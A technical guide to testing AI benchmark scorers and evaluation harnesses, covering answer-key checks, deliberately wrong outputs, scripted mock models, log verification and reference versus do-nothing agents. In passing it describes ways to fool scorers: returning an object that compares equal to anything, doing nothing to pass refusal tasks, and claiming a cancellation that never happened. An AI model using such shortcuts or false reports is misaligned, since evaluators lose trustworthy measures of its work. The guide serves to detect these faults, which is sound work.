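If a benchmark has an answer key, the tester can feed each stored answer to the scorer as if a model had written it, and all of them should get full marks. This test needs no model and very little code, and it covers every question instead of the few that a tester thought of. Inspect Evals recommends building a "gold solver" that returns the right answer to each question for this purpose.

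Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found a serious bug this way in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, which studies what happens when a model's training data include the test questions. They used the MATH benchmark, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems, each with a worked solution that ends in a boxed answer. They scored outputs with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI. When they gave it MATH's own solutions, it marked only about 70% of them correct.

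The harness passed answers to Math-Verify, a library that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. Math-Verify's parser uses the `\boxed{}` around an answer to find the expression, but the harness removed the box from the stored answer first. The parser finds nine-sevenths in `\boxed{\dfrac{9}{7}}` but finds nothing in `\dfrac{9}{7}` alone. The scorer then had nothing to compare the model's answer with, so even a perfect answer got 0. Schaeffer and colleagues reported the problem, and the corrected code passes the whole solution to the parser, including the box. The stored solutions now score 100%.

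Before the fix, a model that solved every problem would have scored about 70%. A model that solved half would have scored about 35% if its correct answers were spread evenly over the affected and unaffected problems.

The eight outputs for 42 might not have exposed this bug. About 70% of the solutions still passed, presumably because the parser could read simpler answers such as whole numbers without a box. Scoring the whole answer key catches the bug because the key contains fractions too.

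The fix dates from August 2025, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that scores from before 23 August may be wrong. They give v0.4.8 as the first corrected version, but that number looks like a mistake. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, list the addition of Math-Verify to some tasks among the changes in v0.4.8, and EleutherAI (2025) had already published a later release by 4 August. Anyone checking an old MATH score should therefore go by the date of the code.

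A score of 100% on the answer key shows that the scorer accepts the benchmark's answers in their stored form. It doesn't show that those answers are right or that the scorer rejects wrong ones.

### Outputs that should fail

A scorer that returns 1 for every output will give the answer key 100%, as a correct scorer would. To catch this error, the tester also needs outputs known to be wrong.

*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) describes a scorer that was close to this extreme. Fetanat trained a language model on maths and coding problems and compared how much improvement different scorers measured. One of the coding benchmarks was HumanEval, which has 164 Python problems, each with a function called check() that contains the tests. A harness should load the model's code and check(), then call check() on the model's function. If a test fails, Python stops with an error.

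Fetanat's harness defined check() but never called it, so no HumanEval test ever ran. A function that did nothing at all could pass.

Fetanat discovered this, along with three more faults, in an audit after the first analysis was written. The tests for APPS, another coding benchmark, were included in the program as text that Python never executed. Six analysis scripts counted a solution as fully correct if it passed more than half of its tests. A solution could also pass any test that compared its output with the right answer by returning an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

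Each of the four faults could turn a failure into a pass, but not the reverse. Scoring the reference solutions would not have revealed the faults, because those solutions would have passed anyway.

The harness had also supplied the reward in three of the training runs, so those models learned from rewards for code that didn't work. Fetanat dropped all three runs and withheld the other trained models' test-based coding scores.

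A few wrong solutions would have exposed these faults, but they have to be wrong in the right way:

| Wrong solution | Expected result | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A function that returns nothing | Fail | The tests never run |
| A function that passes two of three tests | Partial credit at most | The analysis rounds partial credit up |
| A function that returns an object equal to anything | Fail | The model's code controls the comparison |
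| Text that isn't valid Python | Fail | Hardly any |

The invalid text is the easiest to think of and the least useful. Python can't run it, so it should fail even if the harness never runs a test, and a tester who tried only this would be falsely reassured. Testers learn the most from a wrong output that is right in every way except the one being tested. If the key is 42, for example, 142, which contains 42, is a much better choice than "banana".

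Fetanat's repaired harness gives credit only if the program prints a success message after the tests. It passes every reference solution and fails every wrong solution that Fetanat tried. But a repair can also make a harness fail correct solutions. A later revision of the code gave 0 to any problem whose tests it couldn't safely extract, without running the solution. Fetanat's notes require leaving those problems out of the reported accuracy. Testers should rerun both the right and the wrong outputs after each change.

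Even a harness that passes both kinds of test can reject correct work. Fetanat also used MBPP, a set of short Python problems whose tests call a function by name, but the prompts didn't give that name. The reference solutions passed, but models usually used other names. About 94% of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's failed attempts ended with an error because Python couldn't find the expected function. When Fetanat added the name to the prompt, the share of problems that this model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12.5% to 79.4%.

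To catch this in advance, a tester would need to run the scorer on a correct solution with an unexpected name. Its expected score isn't obvious, because the code solves the problem but the tests can't call it. Here the sensible fix was to change the prompt and leave the scorer alone.

### When relabelling the options should change nothing

All these tests use few examples. Löw and colleagues proved that 264 candles were enough for one backtest setup, provided the engine treats stretched prices the same way as the originals. A scorer would need a similar symmetry for a few examples to cover every case.

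One way to test a multiple-choice scorer is to swap the labels of two options and change the model's answer and the key to match. The score should stay the same. More generally, if *S*(output, key) is the score and *σ* is any relabelling of the options, then *S*(*σ*(output), *σ*(key)) should equal *S*(output, key).

With four options, an output of the form "Answer: B" can name any of four letters, and so can the key, which makes 16 combinations. If the condition holds, two tests are enough, one where the letters match and one where they differ. Two tests are still enough for the 100 combinations with ten options. An output of the form "not B but C" has 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations with four options and needs three tests, in which the key is the rejected letter, the chosen letter or neither.

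But real scorers can violate the condition, because some option letters are also English words. Gringras found an example while comparing two frameworks for building agents, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, on two-option questions about AI. When the scorer couldn't find an answer in the expected format, it looked for any capital letter standing alone. If a response began with "I can determine that...", the scorer read the answer as option I.

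Responses from the Agents SDK setup averaged 765 characters, while CrewAI's were usually a single letter, so the bug mostly lowered the Agents SDK's score. The two frameworks appeared to differ by 48 percentage points. After Gringras limited the search to the letters A to E, the difference fell to 15 points, which Gringras still attributes to the format of the responses. The faulty scorer was written later and more hastily than Gringras's main one, which had avoided the bug by accepting only letters that were options for the question.

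The range A to E still includes one English word, "A". Suppose the code takes the first lone capital letter it finds, and a model answers "A transformer uses self-attention, so B." If the key is B, the scorer reads "A" and returns 0. If the two labels are swapped, so that the key is A and the model writes "A transformer uses self-attention, so A.", the scorer again reads "A" but returns 1. The model chose the same option both times, so the symmetry has failed.

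Checking for valid letters helps even less on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose questions can have ten options, A to J. *ABCD* (2026) quotes the patterns its scorer uses. The main pattern takes any letter from A to J that follows "answer is", even if the letter starts a word, so it would extract G from "the answer is Gold". If other methods fail, the scorer takes the last standalone letter from A to J, so it would extract I, a valid option, from "It must be B, I think".

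Fallback rules can matter more for some models than for others. The main pattern in *ABCD*, which is similar to MMLU-Pro's, worked on over 95% of the outputs of most models but on only about 70 to 80% for two DeepSeek models. A faulty fallback could therefore change the models' ranking.

Other published scorers have similar weaknesses:

- *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) requires the letter to stand alone, specifically so that words like "All" and "Backward" don't count as A and B. But "Answer: A cube" would still match A.
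- *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, describes a pattern that accepts any lone capital from A to Z, though the options are only A to D. If the code applies it to full sentences, "I" will count as an answer.
- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on questions about audio, describes a scorer that can search the output for the text of each option and return the first match. If the options are "male" and "female", in that order, it will read "a female voice" as "male". With the options the other way round, it will get the answer right.

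A tester can check the symmetry by writing outputs with gaps for the option letters. The tester then fills the gaps in every possible way and confirms that the score depends only on whether the chosen option matches the key. Four options can be relabelled in 24 ways, so the check takes almost no time. A scorer is more likely to pass if it accepts only a letter in brackets after a fixed marker, as in "Answer: (B)", because ordinary words rarely appear in that position.

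### Free text

Even a scorer with perfect symmetry between letters must handle unlimited phrasings of an answer. The theorem about backtest engines also relied on a candle having only four prices, whereas an output can have any length. Free text has no counterpart to stretching the price scale, which changes the right answer predictably. "42, not 24" and "24, not 42" contain the same words and numbers but give different answers. Replacing a word with a synonym usually preserves the meaning, but someone has to judge whether it did.

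Passing tests on free text therefore prove only that the scorer handles those particular outputs correctly. Extending the result to a whole class of outputs assumes that the code treats every member alike, which reading the code can sometimes justify. The text-search scorer, for example, is simple enough for a reader to confirm that it will find "42" in any output that contains it. But that shows only that the code follows its rule, and the rule is wrong for "142", which it accepts as a match for "42".

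A random sample of real outputs can support a more general conclusion than hand-picked ones. Suppose a tester draws 300 outputs at random, scores them by hand and finds that the code agrees on all of them. If the code were wrong on 1% of such outputs, the chance of full agreement would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true error rate is probably lower than 1%.

That estimate applies only to outputs like those in the sample. A sample of CrewAI's one-letter responses would have shown no errors in Gringras's scorer, even though the same code often failed on the longer responses from the Agents SDK. A new model or prompt can also change the style of the outputs, and the tester would then need a new sample.

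Tests of the scorer can't catch some faults, such as errors in the prompt. In the same comparison of frameworks, the harness left the answer options out of the BBQ prompt. Gringras noticed that no model ever chose "unknown", which looked like strong evidence of bias but resulted from the missing options.

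## Running the whole harness with a scripted model to check totals and logs

A run of the whole harness could have caught the missing BBQ options, because a scripted model can save every prompt it receives and the tester can check that each one contains all the options. The same run also exercises the code that counts items, retries failed calls, averages scores and writes the log, which scorer tests don't run.

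### Swapping out the model

Inspect includes a scripted model, `mockllm/model`. Users can select it like any other model, and the rest of the harness runs as usual. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* tells contributors to keep tests deterministic by using mockllm for model outputs and replacing calls to outside services with fixed responses. METR's *Contributing*, a guide for developers of its evaluation platform Hawk, describes a local test setup that offers mockllm and a "dead-model", presumably for testing what happens when a model is unavailable.

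EvalScope, another open-source harness, works in much the same way. According to its *Custom Model Evaluation*, every model is code with a `generate` function that takes a conversation and returns an output. EvalScope's MockLLM ignores the conversation and returns one fixed text.

For a first test, a scripted model that gives the same answer to every question is enough. On a multiple-choice benchmark, a model that always answers B should score exactly the share of questions whose correct answer is B, which the tester can count in the answer key. If every question has four options and one right answer, the scores from four separate runs, always answering A, B, C or D, should add up to 1.

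When a run includes several kinds of result, the scripted model should choose each output based on the question. Returning outputs in a fixed order is risky because harnesses often run many questions at once, so the third request may not come from the third question. Running one question at a time would avoid this, but it would also hide faults that appear only when questions run in parallel.

Some scripted models also have to return numbers. According to lm-evaluation-harness's *LM Base Class*, a model needs one function that writes text and two that return the log-probability of a given text. In many multiple-choice tasks, the harness gets this number for each option and takes the option with the highest number as the model's answer. A scripted model could return −1 for the option it should choose and −2 for the others. A test that returns the same number for every option is also useful,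 because a harness that breaks ties by taking the first option will then always choose A.

*Function mockModel* documents a scripted model for Genkit, a framework for building AI applications. The model stores and counts every request it receives, so the tester can check the harness's log against a record that the harness didn't write.

### A run of ten items

Suppose a harness asks ten questions, each worth one point. It retries a call if the provider returns an error, but it doesn't retry a timeout. The script is:

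| Item | What the scripted model does | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Returns the right answer | 5 |
| 6 | Fails on the first call, then returns the right answer | 2 |
| 7–8 | Returns a wrong answer | 2 |
| 9 | Returns text in which the scorer can't find an answer | 1 |
| 10 | Times out | 1 |

Items 6 and 10 need a model that can fail on demand. LangChain, a framework for building applications with language models, has a fake model that can raise an error at a chosen turn or on every call. In EvalScope, a tester could write a `generate` function that does the same. The function can raise the timeout error immediately, which avoids the wait but doesn't test the timer.

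Six answers are right. The accuracy depends on what the harness does with the rest:

| What the harness does | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every item | 6/10 | 0.600 |
| Drops the timeout | 6/9 | 0.667 |
| Drops the timeout and the unparseable item | 6/8 | 0.750 |
| Logs the failed call as an extra item | 6/11 | 0.545 |
| Records the timeout as a success | 7/10 | 0.700 |

These results all differ, but two faults can cancel out. A harness that logs the failed call as an extra item and also drops the timeout will report 6/10, the correct accuracy, and its log will contain ten items. The tester can catch this by comparing the items' identifiers, since item 6 appears twice and item 10 is missing. The tester can also allow three retries and make item 6 fail three times before it succeeds. The extra items then bring the total to 13, or 11 if the harness drops both problem items,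 so no combination of these faults gives 0.600.

Harnesses usually report a standard error as well, which estimates how much the accuracy would vary with a different set of similar questions. The squared deviations of the ten scores from their mean of 0.6 add up to 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.4. The variance is 2.4/10 if the code divides by *n* and 2.4/9 if it divides by *n* − 1. Dividing the variance by 10 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.155 in the first case and 0.163 in the second.

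UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* defines Inspect's variance as the sample variance and uses *n* − 1 degrees of freedom for the default confidence interval, so Inspect should report a standard error of 0.163. A short run suits this check better, because dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1 changes the standard error by about 5% with ten items but only 0.05% with 1,000.

The confidence intervals provide two more known answers. Inspect's default 95% interval should run from 0.231 to 0.969. For scores that can only be 0 or 1, UK AISI recommends the Wilson interval, which should run from 0.313 to 0.832. Checking the standard error alone isn't enough, because a harness that drops two items and reports 0.750 has a standard error of 0.164, which is easy to mistake for the correct value.

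### A policy for missing results

Scores of 0.600, 0.667 and 0.750 are each correct under some policy for missing results. Maier-Paape and Platen wanted backtesting engines to offer declared modes for a similar problem, the undecidable candle. Applied to item 10, the worst-case mode counts the timeout as wrong (0.600), the best-case mode counts it as right (0.700), and "ignore" drops it (0.667). "Exact" would rerun the item until it produces an answer. A score of 0.700 is therefore a bug in one harness but would be correct in another that declared the best-case mode.

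The range is more trustworthy here than in a backtest because a missing result affects only its own question, whereas a trade in one candle affects later trades. If item 9 counts as wrong, the accuracy without the timeout would have been either 0.600 or 0.700.

Inspect counts a badly formatted answer as wrong but leaves an item out of the average if the scorer couldn't judge it. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example that anyone can run as a known-answer test. It has one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one error during scoring and one unparseable verdict from a judge model (an AI model used as a scorer). The accuracy should be 0.5, because only the first two items are scored.

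Errors depend on settings that UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes. If the timeout raises an error, Inspect should treat the ten-item run as follows:

| Settings | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Defaults | The run stops at the error, and the log's status is "error" |
| `fail_on_error=False` | 0.667, with status "success" |
| `fail_on_error=False` and `score_on_error=True` | 0.600, with status "success" |

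The last result assumes that the scorer marks an item without a model output as wrong. If the scorer raises an error on such an item, the accuracy goes back to 0.667. An accuracy of 0.750 would indicate a bug under any of these settings, because the unparseable text in item 9 came from the model being tested.

The run also tests Inspect's error limit exactly at its boundary. With `fail_on_error=0.1`, Inspect tolerates errors in up to 10% of items, so this ten-item run should finish with one timeout and fail with two.

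A harness may log a timeout as a limit rather than an error. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists one field for an error that halted an item and another for a limit that halted it, such as a time limit. The tester should script both kinds of halt.

Whether it is fairer to drop timeouts or count them as wrong depends on what caused them. Dropping them gives a better estimate if the provider had an outage, but it inflates the score if the questions timed out because they were hard and needed long reasoning.

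Retries can also raise a score. Say an agent solves a task on 30% of attempts, fails on 30% and crashes on 40%. It scores 30% if crashes count as failures. With one retry after each crash, it scores 30% + 40% × 30% = 42%, although the agent hasn't improved. UK AISI recommends checking, once a run is finished, that the results for retried items don't differ significantly from the rest. A scripted model can only test whether the harness retries when it should.

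### Checking the log against the script

The log corresponds to a backtest's trade ledger, and the tester can work out most of its contents in advance. For the ten-item run, with every item counted, the expected values are:

| Check | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Item identifiers | 1 to 10, once each |
| Attempts | 11, of which two belong to item 6 |
| Retries | 1, on item 6, with the original error kept |
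| Items that ended in an error | 1, item 10 |
| Stored prompts and outputs | Identical to the scripted model's own copies |
| Output tokens | 511 |
| Versions | The installed packages, the commit of the code and the task version |
| Accuracy recomputed from the log alone | 0.600 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. The total is 511 because the scripted model reports 1 output token for item 1, 2 for item 2, 4 for item 3 and so on, up to 256 for item 9. These counts don't have to match the real lengths of the outputs. Doubling them makes a single mistake easy to locate. For example, a total of 479 means that the harness missed item 6, which has 32 tokens, and 543 means that it counted item 6 twice.

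Stored outputs should match character for character, so the script should include text that software often alters, such as leading spaces, line breaks and non-Latin letters. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists several similar faults fixed in Inspect in October 2026. In one, the logged inputs and outputs changed if an agent later edited an earlier message. The ten-item run wouldn't have caught this, because its questions have no later turns. In others, token counts were too low when one call sent several billed requests, and Inspect read cut-off log files as empty.

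The version fields matter when someone compares two runs. Inspect records whether the code had uncommitted changes, and the tester can check this by running the harness with an uncommitted edit and reading the log. Inspect Evals also asks contributors to raise an evaluation's version number whenever a change could affect its results.

The tester should recompute the accuracy with a few lines of separate code that read each item's score and apply the declared policy. Inspect's `recompute_metrics()` function recalculates totals from a log, but it uses the harness's own metric definitions, so any error in those definitions will also affect the recalculated total.

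Averaging repeated attempts can hide missing scores. Inspect can run every question several times, and by default it averages each question's scores before calculating the overall accuracy. In an example from UK AISI, a question has one correct attempt and one unscored attempt, but its average is 1.0 and the count of unscored items is 0. If this happened on every question, the log would show an accuracy of 1.0 and nothing unscored, although half the attempts had no score. The log still contains the original result of each attempt, so the separate code should start from those results.

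### A harness that recorded failures as successes

In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) describe a worse error in their own software than counting a timeout as a success. Their 3,700-line harness compared AI agents on machine-learning research tasks, with a client written in Python and a backend in Go. A default value in one language hid the verdict computed in the other, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the outputs didn't reveal the problem. Gilda and Gilda found it only by examining the database in detail.

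Gilda and Gilda don't show the code or report how much the fault changed their scores. Such a fault can arise when the function that stores results has a `success` argument that defaults to true. If the calling code doesn't pass the verdict, every result is stored as a success. The backend and the storing function can each pass their own tests, because the backend computes the right verdict and the function stores whatever it receives.

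The integration tests ran all the parts together and still missed this fault. If every script in a test succeeds, a harness that records failures as successes stores the same results as a correct one. The test therefore needs a script that must fail, and it has to read the verdict from the database instead of the screen output. In the ten-item run, a harness that recorded all four failures as successes would report 1.000.

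Gilda and Gilda also changed the format of their results 13 times in five weeks, usually because a later analysis needed a field they hadn't stored. They recommend giving the format a version number from the first day, because otherwise an analysis script may compare results from incompatible versions without warning. A test can give the script a log in an old format and check that the script either converts it correctly or rejects it.

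### What a scripted model leaves out

mockllm replaces the code that communicates with the provider as well as the model, so the ten-item run tests neither.

Providers limit the length of an output, and the default limits vary. According to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, Inspect sets a limit of at least 32,000 tokens when it reaches Claude models through LiteLLM, software that forwards requests to many providers. LiteLLM's own default is 4,096. An answer truncated at 4,096 tokens may never reach its final line, and the scorer would then count it as wrong. Until a fix on 31 October 2026, a per-request limit cut off some long responses from Google's Gemini models in Inspect.

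A chat template uses a set layout and special markers to turn a conversation into the single text a model reads. If a model has no template, the LM Evaluation Harness can fall back on a generic one, but its code warns that this is "very error-prone" because the model may have learned a different layout. A scripted model returns the same output whatever the layout, so its scores won't reveal a wrong template.

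Scripted tool calls are usually well formed, but real ones may not be. When Gemini produces a malformed call, LiteLLM reports that the model stopped normally. Inspect therefore has to detect the error from the response, which is either empty or contains a function call written out as code. Inspect then retries up to three times.

**Settings.** Since the version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic's API has rejected the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's outputs are. Inspect leaves the setting out and logs a warning. A tester who sets the temperature to zero in a run with mockllm won't learn from that run that the setting has no effect on Claude.

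**Rate limits and load.** Providers refuse requests that arrive too quickly. A scripted error can test the code that retries them, but it can't show how many parallel requests a provider will accept. Parallel requests can also cause other faults. Until early October 2026, for example, if Inspect sent several requests at once to models running through Hugging Face's software, some requests could run with the first request's model and settings.

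A mock server outside the harness can partly test the harness's client code. PyPI's *A mock server that mimics OpenAI and Anthropic API formats for testing* describes a package that runs such a server locally, so the real client code has to send requests and read the replies. The package is also called mockllm but is separate from Inspect's. The tester still writes the replies, so someone who misunderstands a provider's format may make the same mistake in the harness and in the test.

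### Replaying recorded responses

Recording real replies avoids that problem. *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (Docker, 2026) explains how this works in cagent, Docker's software for building and running AI agents. During recording, cagent forwards each request to the provider and saves the full request and response in a file called a cassette. During replay, it returns the saved responses without contacting the provider, so the results are the same every time and cost nothing.

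| What the scripted model misses | What replay can test |
|---|---|
| Truncation | How the harness handles a truncated response, if the recording contains one |
| Tool calls | Real formats, as they were on the day of the recording |
| Chat templates | Later changes, if the harness applies the template itself, but not a template that was wrong from the start |
| Rate limits | How the harness handles a recorded refusal, but not its behaviour under load |

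The recording has to capture each response as the provider sent it. The LM Evaluation Harness can store responses in a database and reuse them, but it stores them after the client code has processed them. Replaying them skips the code that reads the provider's format, which is the code that most needs testing on real examples.

Inspect's logs are a possible source of recordings. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect saves the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every call that ends in an error. A setting makes it save them for all calls. These records can differ slightly from what the provider received. For example, for Claude models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to several providers, Inspect adds some markers after copying the request for the log.

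A replay test also needs a rule for requests that aren't in the recording. The LM Evaluation Harness sends them to the real model. That is sensible when the recording is used to save money, but in a test it means scoring an output that nobody has checked instead of one with a known score. Bernstein, a small open-source tool for running AI agents, has a replay mode that stops with an error instead. This is safer because if someone changes the prompt by accident, the requests no longer match and the test fails.

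Inspect's cache keeps model responses for a week by default, according to UK AISI. A test that relied on it would pass for seven days and then start calling the real model. Until late October 2026, some runs used the one-week limit even if the user had set the responses never to expire.

The harness also has to recognise which requests are the same. Inspect compares the generation settings, the available tools and the attempt number, among other things. Without the attempt number, five attempts at a question would all return one stored output, and a model that is right half the time would appear to get each question right either five times or never. A tester can check for this by running a scripted model that returns a different output on every call and confirming that the log contains five different outputs. lmms-eval is a harness for models that also handle images and other media. Its *Response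 Cache* lists 34 tests of the storage code, including tests for requests that the code might confuse with each other. lmms-eval logs every response but reuses only the deterministic ones.

Someone has to read each recorded response and decide on its correct score before the harness scores it, or the expected value will be "implementation-derived", in Mughal and Bilal's term. This takes longer than writing a response with the score already in mind, so most testers will probably want a few recorded responses and many scripted ones.

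Recordings also go out of date. A request recorded before Anthropic's API began rejecting its temperature setting would still succeed in replay. Inspect Evals therefore asks contributors to run a few real samples as well, and suggests a cheap model for early tests. Nobody can know the accuracy of a real run in advance, but many of the log checks still apply. For example, each item should appear once, and the reported accuracy should match the scores in the log.

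## Testing agent tasks with solutions, empty runs and shortcuts

On agent tasks, the harness has to score what the agent did as well as what it wrote. A tester therefore needs known final states, such as the contents of a database, in addition to known text outputs.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel booking R17 and refund the $120 it cost. The customer also has a booking R18, which should stay as it is. The tester can script five runs and decide in advance which should pass:

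| Run | R17 | R18 | Refund | Final message | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Cancelled | Active | $120 | "R17 is cancelled" | Pass |
| Do-nothing agent | Active | Active | None | (empty) | Fail |
| False claim | Active | Active | None | "R17 is cancelled" | Fail |
| Refund first, then cancel | Cancelled | Active | $120 | "You'll get $120 back" | Pass |
| Cancel everything | Cancelled | Cancelled | $120 | "R17 is cancelled" | Fail |

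A scorer that searches the final message for "cancelled" scores the reference solution and the do-nothing agent correctly but gets the other three runs wrong. A scorer that reads R17 and the refund from the database gets only the "cancel everything" run wrong, because it doesn't check R18.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe software that writes scorers for agent tasks. They instruct it to use the database as the deciding evidence whenever the database and the transcript are both relevant to a requirement, so a false claim like the one above should fail.

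### The reference solution and the do-nothing agent

A reference solution is a stored solution that should receive full marks. A do-nothing agent takes no useful action and should fail every task that requires work. Running both on a task has four possible results:

| Reference solution | Do-nothing agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The task is solvable, and the scorer can tell a solution from no work at all |
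| Fails | Fails | The environment is broken, the reference solution is wrong, or the scorer is too strict |
| Passes | Passes | The task starts out solved, the scorer checks too little, or the right response is to change nothing |
| Fails | Passes | The scorer reverses its verdicts or expects the starting state |

Harbor is the official harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal. One command runs all the reference solutions:

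`harbor run -d terminal-bench/terminal-bench-2 -a oracle`

Harbor's *Running Terminal-Bench* recommends this as a check that the harness is installed correctly. (Harbor's "oracle" is a solution, not a test oracle.)

The check is useful because a reference solution that passed on its developers' machines can fail elsewhere. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, 22 failed their own tests, 10 gave no verdict and one environment didn't build. They attributed all 33 failures to their own setup and excluded those tasks. An agent that copied every reference solution would have scored 50% on that setup, and anyone who had run only a model would probably have blamed it for the failures.

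*Anchor* (2026) reports that the reference solutions for 300 tasks in Odoo, a business management program, all received full marks, and that the do-nothing run scored zero on every task. Both runs used the same scoring script as the agents' runs, which matters because a separate test script could have different bugs.

*MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the reference solution and the untouched starting state for each of 48 tasks for teams of agents, half in business applications and half in software projects. All 48 reference solutions passed, and none of the starting states did. Chen and colleagues also confirmed that all 24 software projects could be built from their starting states, so those states failed because work was missing, not because the code wouldn't compile. The reference solutions are especially important here because no system fully solved more than three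 of the 48 tasks, and without them it would be hard to tell a very difficult task from an impossible one.

A tester can create the correct final state by writing records straight into the database, which is enough to test the scorer. Running a script that uses only the agent's tools takes longer, but it shows that an agent could complete the task. Chen and colleagues ran such scripts for their business tasks and found a mistake in a task that required refunds. After a completed refund, the ticketing software marks the original payment as "refunded", but the scorer required "confirmed". A tester who wrote the records by hand could easily have typed "confirmed" and missed the problem.

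One run of each test may not be enough. Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran their tests three times on 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. The verdicts changed between runs on two of the tasks.

### Failing for the right reason

A run can fail for a reason the tester didn't intend. Suppose a tester scripts a double refund to see whether the scorer detects it, but misspells the order number. The run will fail because no refund went through, and the tester won't learn whether the scorer can detect a double refund.

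Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, avoid this by naming the check that each wrong run should fail. Their benchmark has 24 kinds of task and up to three checks per task:

- The goal check asks whether the final state is correct.
- The process check asks whether the agent broke a rule on the way.
- The evidence check asks whether the agent's report supports its claims.

Each reference solution had to pass every check that applied, and an agent that finished immediately had to fail the goal check. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also scripted 147 wrong solutions, four to ten for each kind of task, and confirmed that each failed only the check it targeted.

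Some of these scripts deal with unclear replies. In half of the 24 kinds of task, an operation such as a refund first returns a status like "processing". Each task has two versions, one where the refund went through and one where it didn't. A script that always retries pays twice when the refund went through, and fails the process check. A script that never retries leaves the customer unpaid when the refund didn't go through, and fails the goal check. An agent that looks up the refund before acting can pass both versions.

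Even this many tests missed some errors. After 15 models had completed 1,080 runs, a separately written scorer disagreed with the original on 12 results. The new scorer was wrong in nine cases, and the original had accepted faulty evidence in three. None of those three errors changed whether the agent had reached its goal. An AI assistant that had helped build the original scorers also wrote the new one, so the two may share errors.

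*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) used scripted agents to test a benchmark about following a project plan. Over 44 turns, a user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished ones again. The agent should do each step after the steps it depends on, and only once unless the user clearly orders a repeat. It must write a receipt each time, with the step's code and a new order number, and the scorer looks for exact matches. A scripted agent that always gave the right receipts scored 200 out of 200.

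In one version of the benchmark, a separate module tracks the plan and blocks any step that breaks the rules. When Zhang, Kweon and Han deliberately corrupted this module, the perfect agent scored 0 out of 15. If it had still scored 15, the harness probably would not have been using the module.

### When doing nothing is the right answer

The do-nothing agent should fail only the tasks that require work. Some tasks test whether an agent will refuse a request, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it, and a correct refusal leaves the database untouched.

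*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that such tasks made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. An agent that returned empty responses passed them all, because the scorer required only an unchanged database. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024. The GPT-4o agent could score lower because it could lose points by making changes it should have refused.

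Princeton's benchmark page *τ-bench (airline, original)* now lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems in the scoring or the task description, and offers a version without them. In 2026, Sierra, which develops τ-bench, added many fixes from users to the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

The do-nothing agent still does well. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested 146 airline and banking tasks from tau2-bench for their November 2026 paper. In 24 of the airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database. For 23 of those, no other check counts towards the score, so the do-nothing agent gets full marks. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) in the original benchmark, so the number doesn't seem to have fallen, although the two teams counted differently.

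The problem is hard to fix because a scorer that reads only the database can't distinguish a well-explained refusal from no reply. The benchmark can also use a judge model to check the conversation, but that check doesn't count towards the score in any of the tasks Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested.

A simpler remedy would be to use pairs, as *AGIBenchmark* does for unclear refunds. Each ticket that the agent mustn't change could be paired with a similar one that it must change, and the agent would get credit only for handling both correctly. The do-nothing agent would then score zero on every pair. Where that isn't practical, developers can at least publish the do-nothing score next to the models' scores, so that readers know an agent can score 38% by doing nothing.

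### What the pair leaves uncovered

A scorer can pass the reference solution and fail the do-nothing agent, yet still make two kinds of error. *Introducing Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls them false fails, where the scorer rejects a correct solution, and false passes, where a run satisfies the scorer without doing the work.

Shi and colleagues wanted a small set of very hard tasks, so they started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept those that leading models mostly failed. An AI model then removed tasks that looked broken, and people reviewed the remaining 307. They judged roughly a third of the hardest candidates to be broken too. Three of their examples show why the basic pair isn't enough:

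| Benchmark | Problem with the task | Test most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | The environment never sends events that the task needs, so every run times out | The reference solution |
| SWE-bench Pro | The scorer requires exact names and message formats that the instructions don't mention | A correct solution that differs from the reference |
| CRUST-Bench | The scorer doesn't check that the program did the computation | A scripted shortcut |

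The reference solution for the SWE-bench Pro task would probably pass, because it would already have the required names.

### Correct solutions that differ from the reference

To look for false fails, a tester writes a second correct solution that differs from the reference in a way the instructions allow. Chen and colleagues did this for 12 of their tasks. In one, the agent assigns households to flats and prepares a handover record for each. The alternative solution gave a household a different suitable flat and updated the handover record to match. The scorer accepted all 12 alternatives and rejected 36 results that Chen and colleagues had deliberately broken.

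A smaller variation can be enough to test a scorer. One test in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of scoring faults in an agent benchmark, uses an accepted alternative spelling of a required output.

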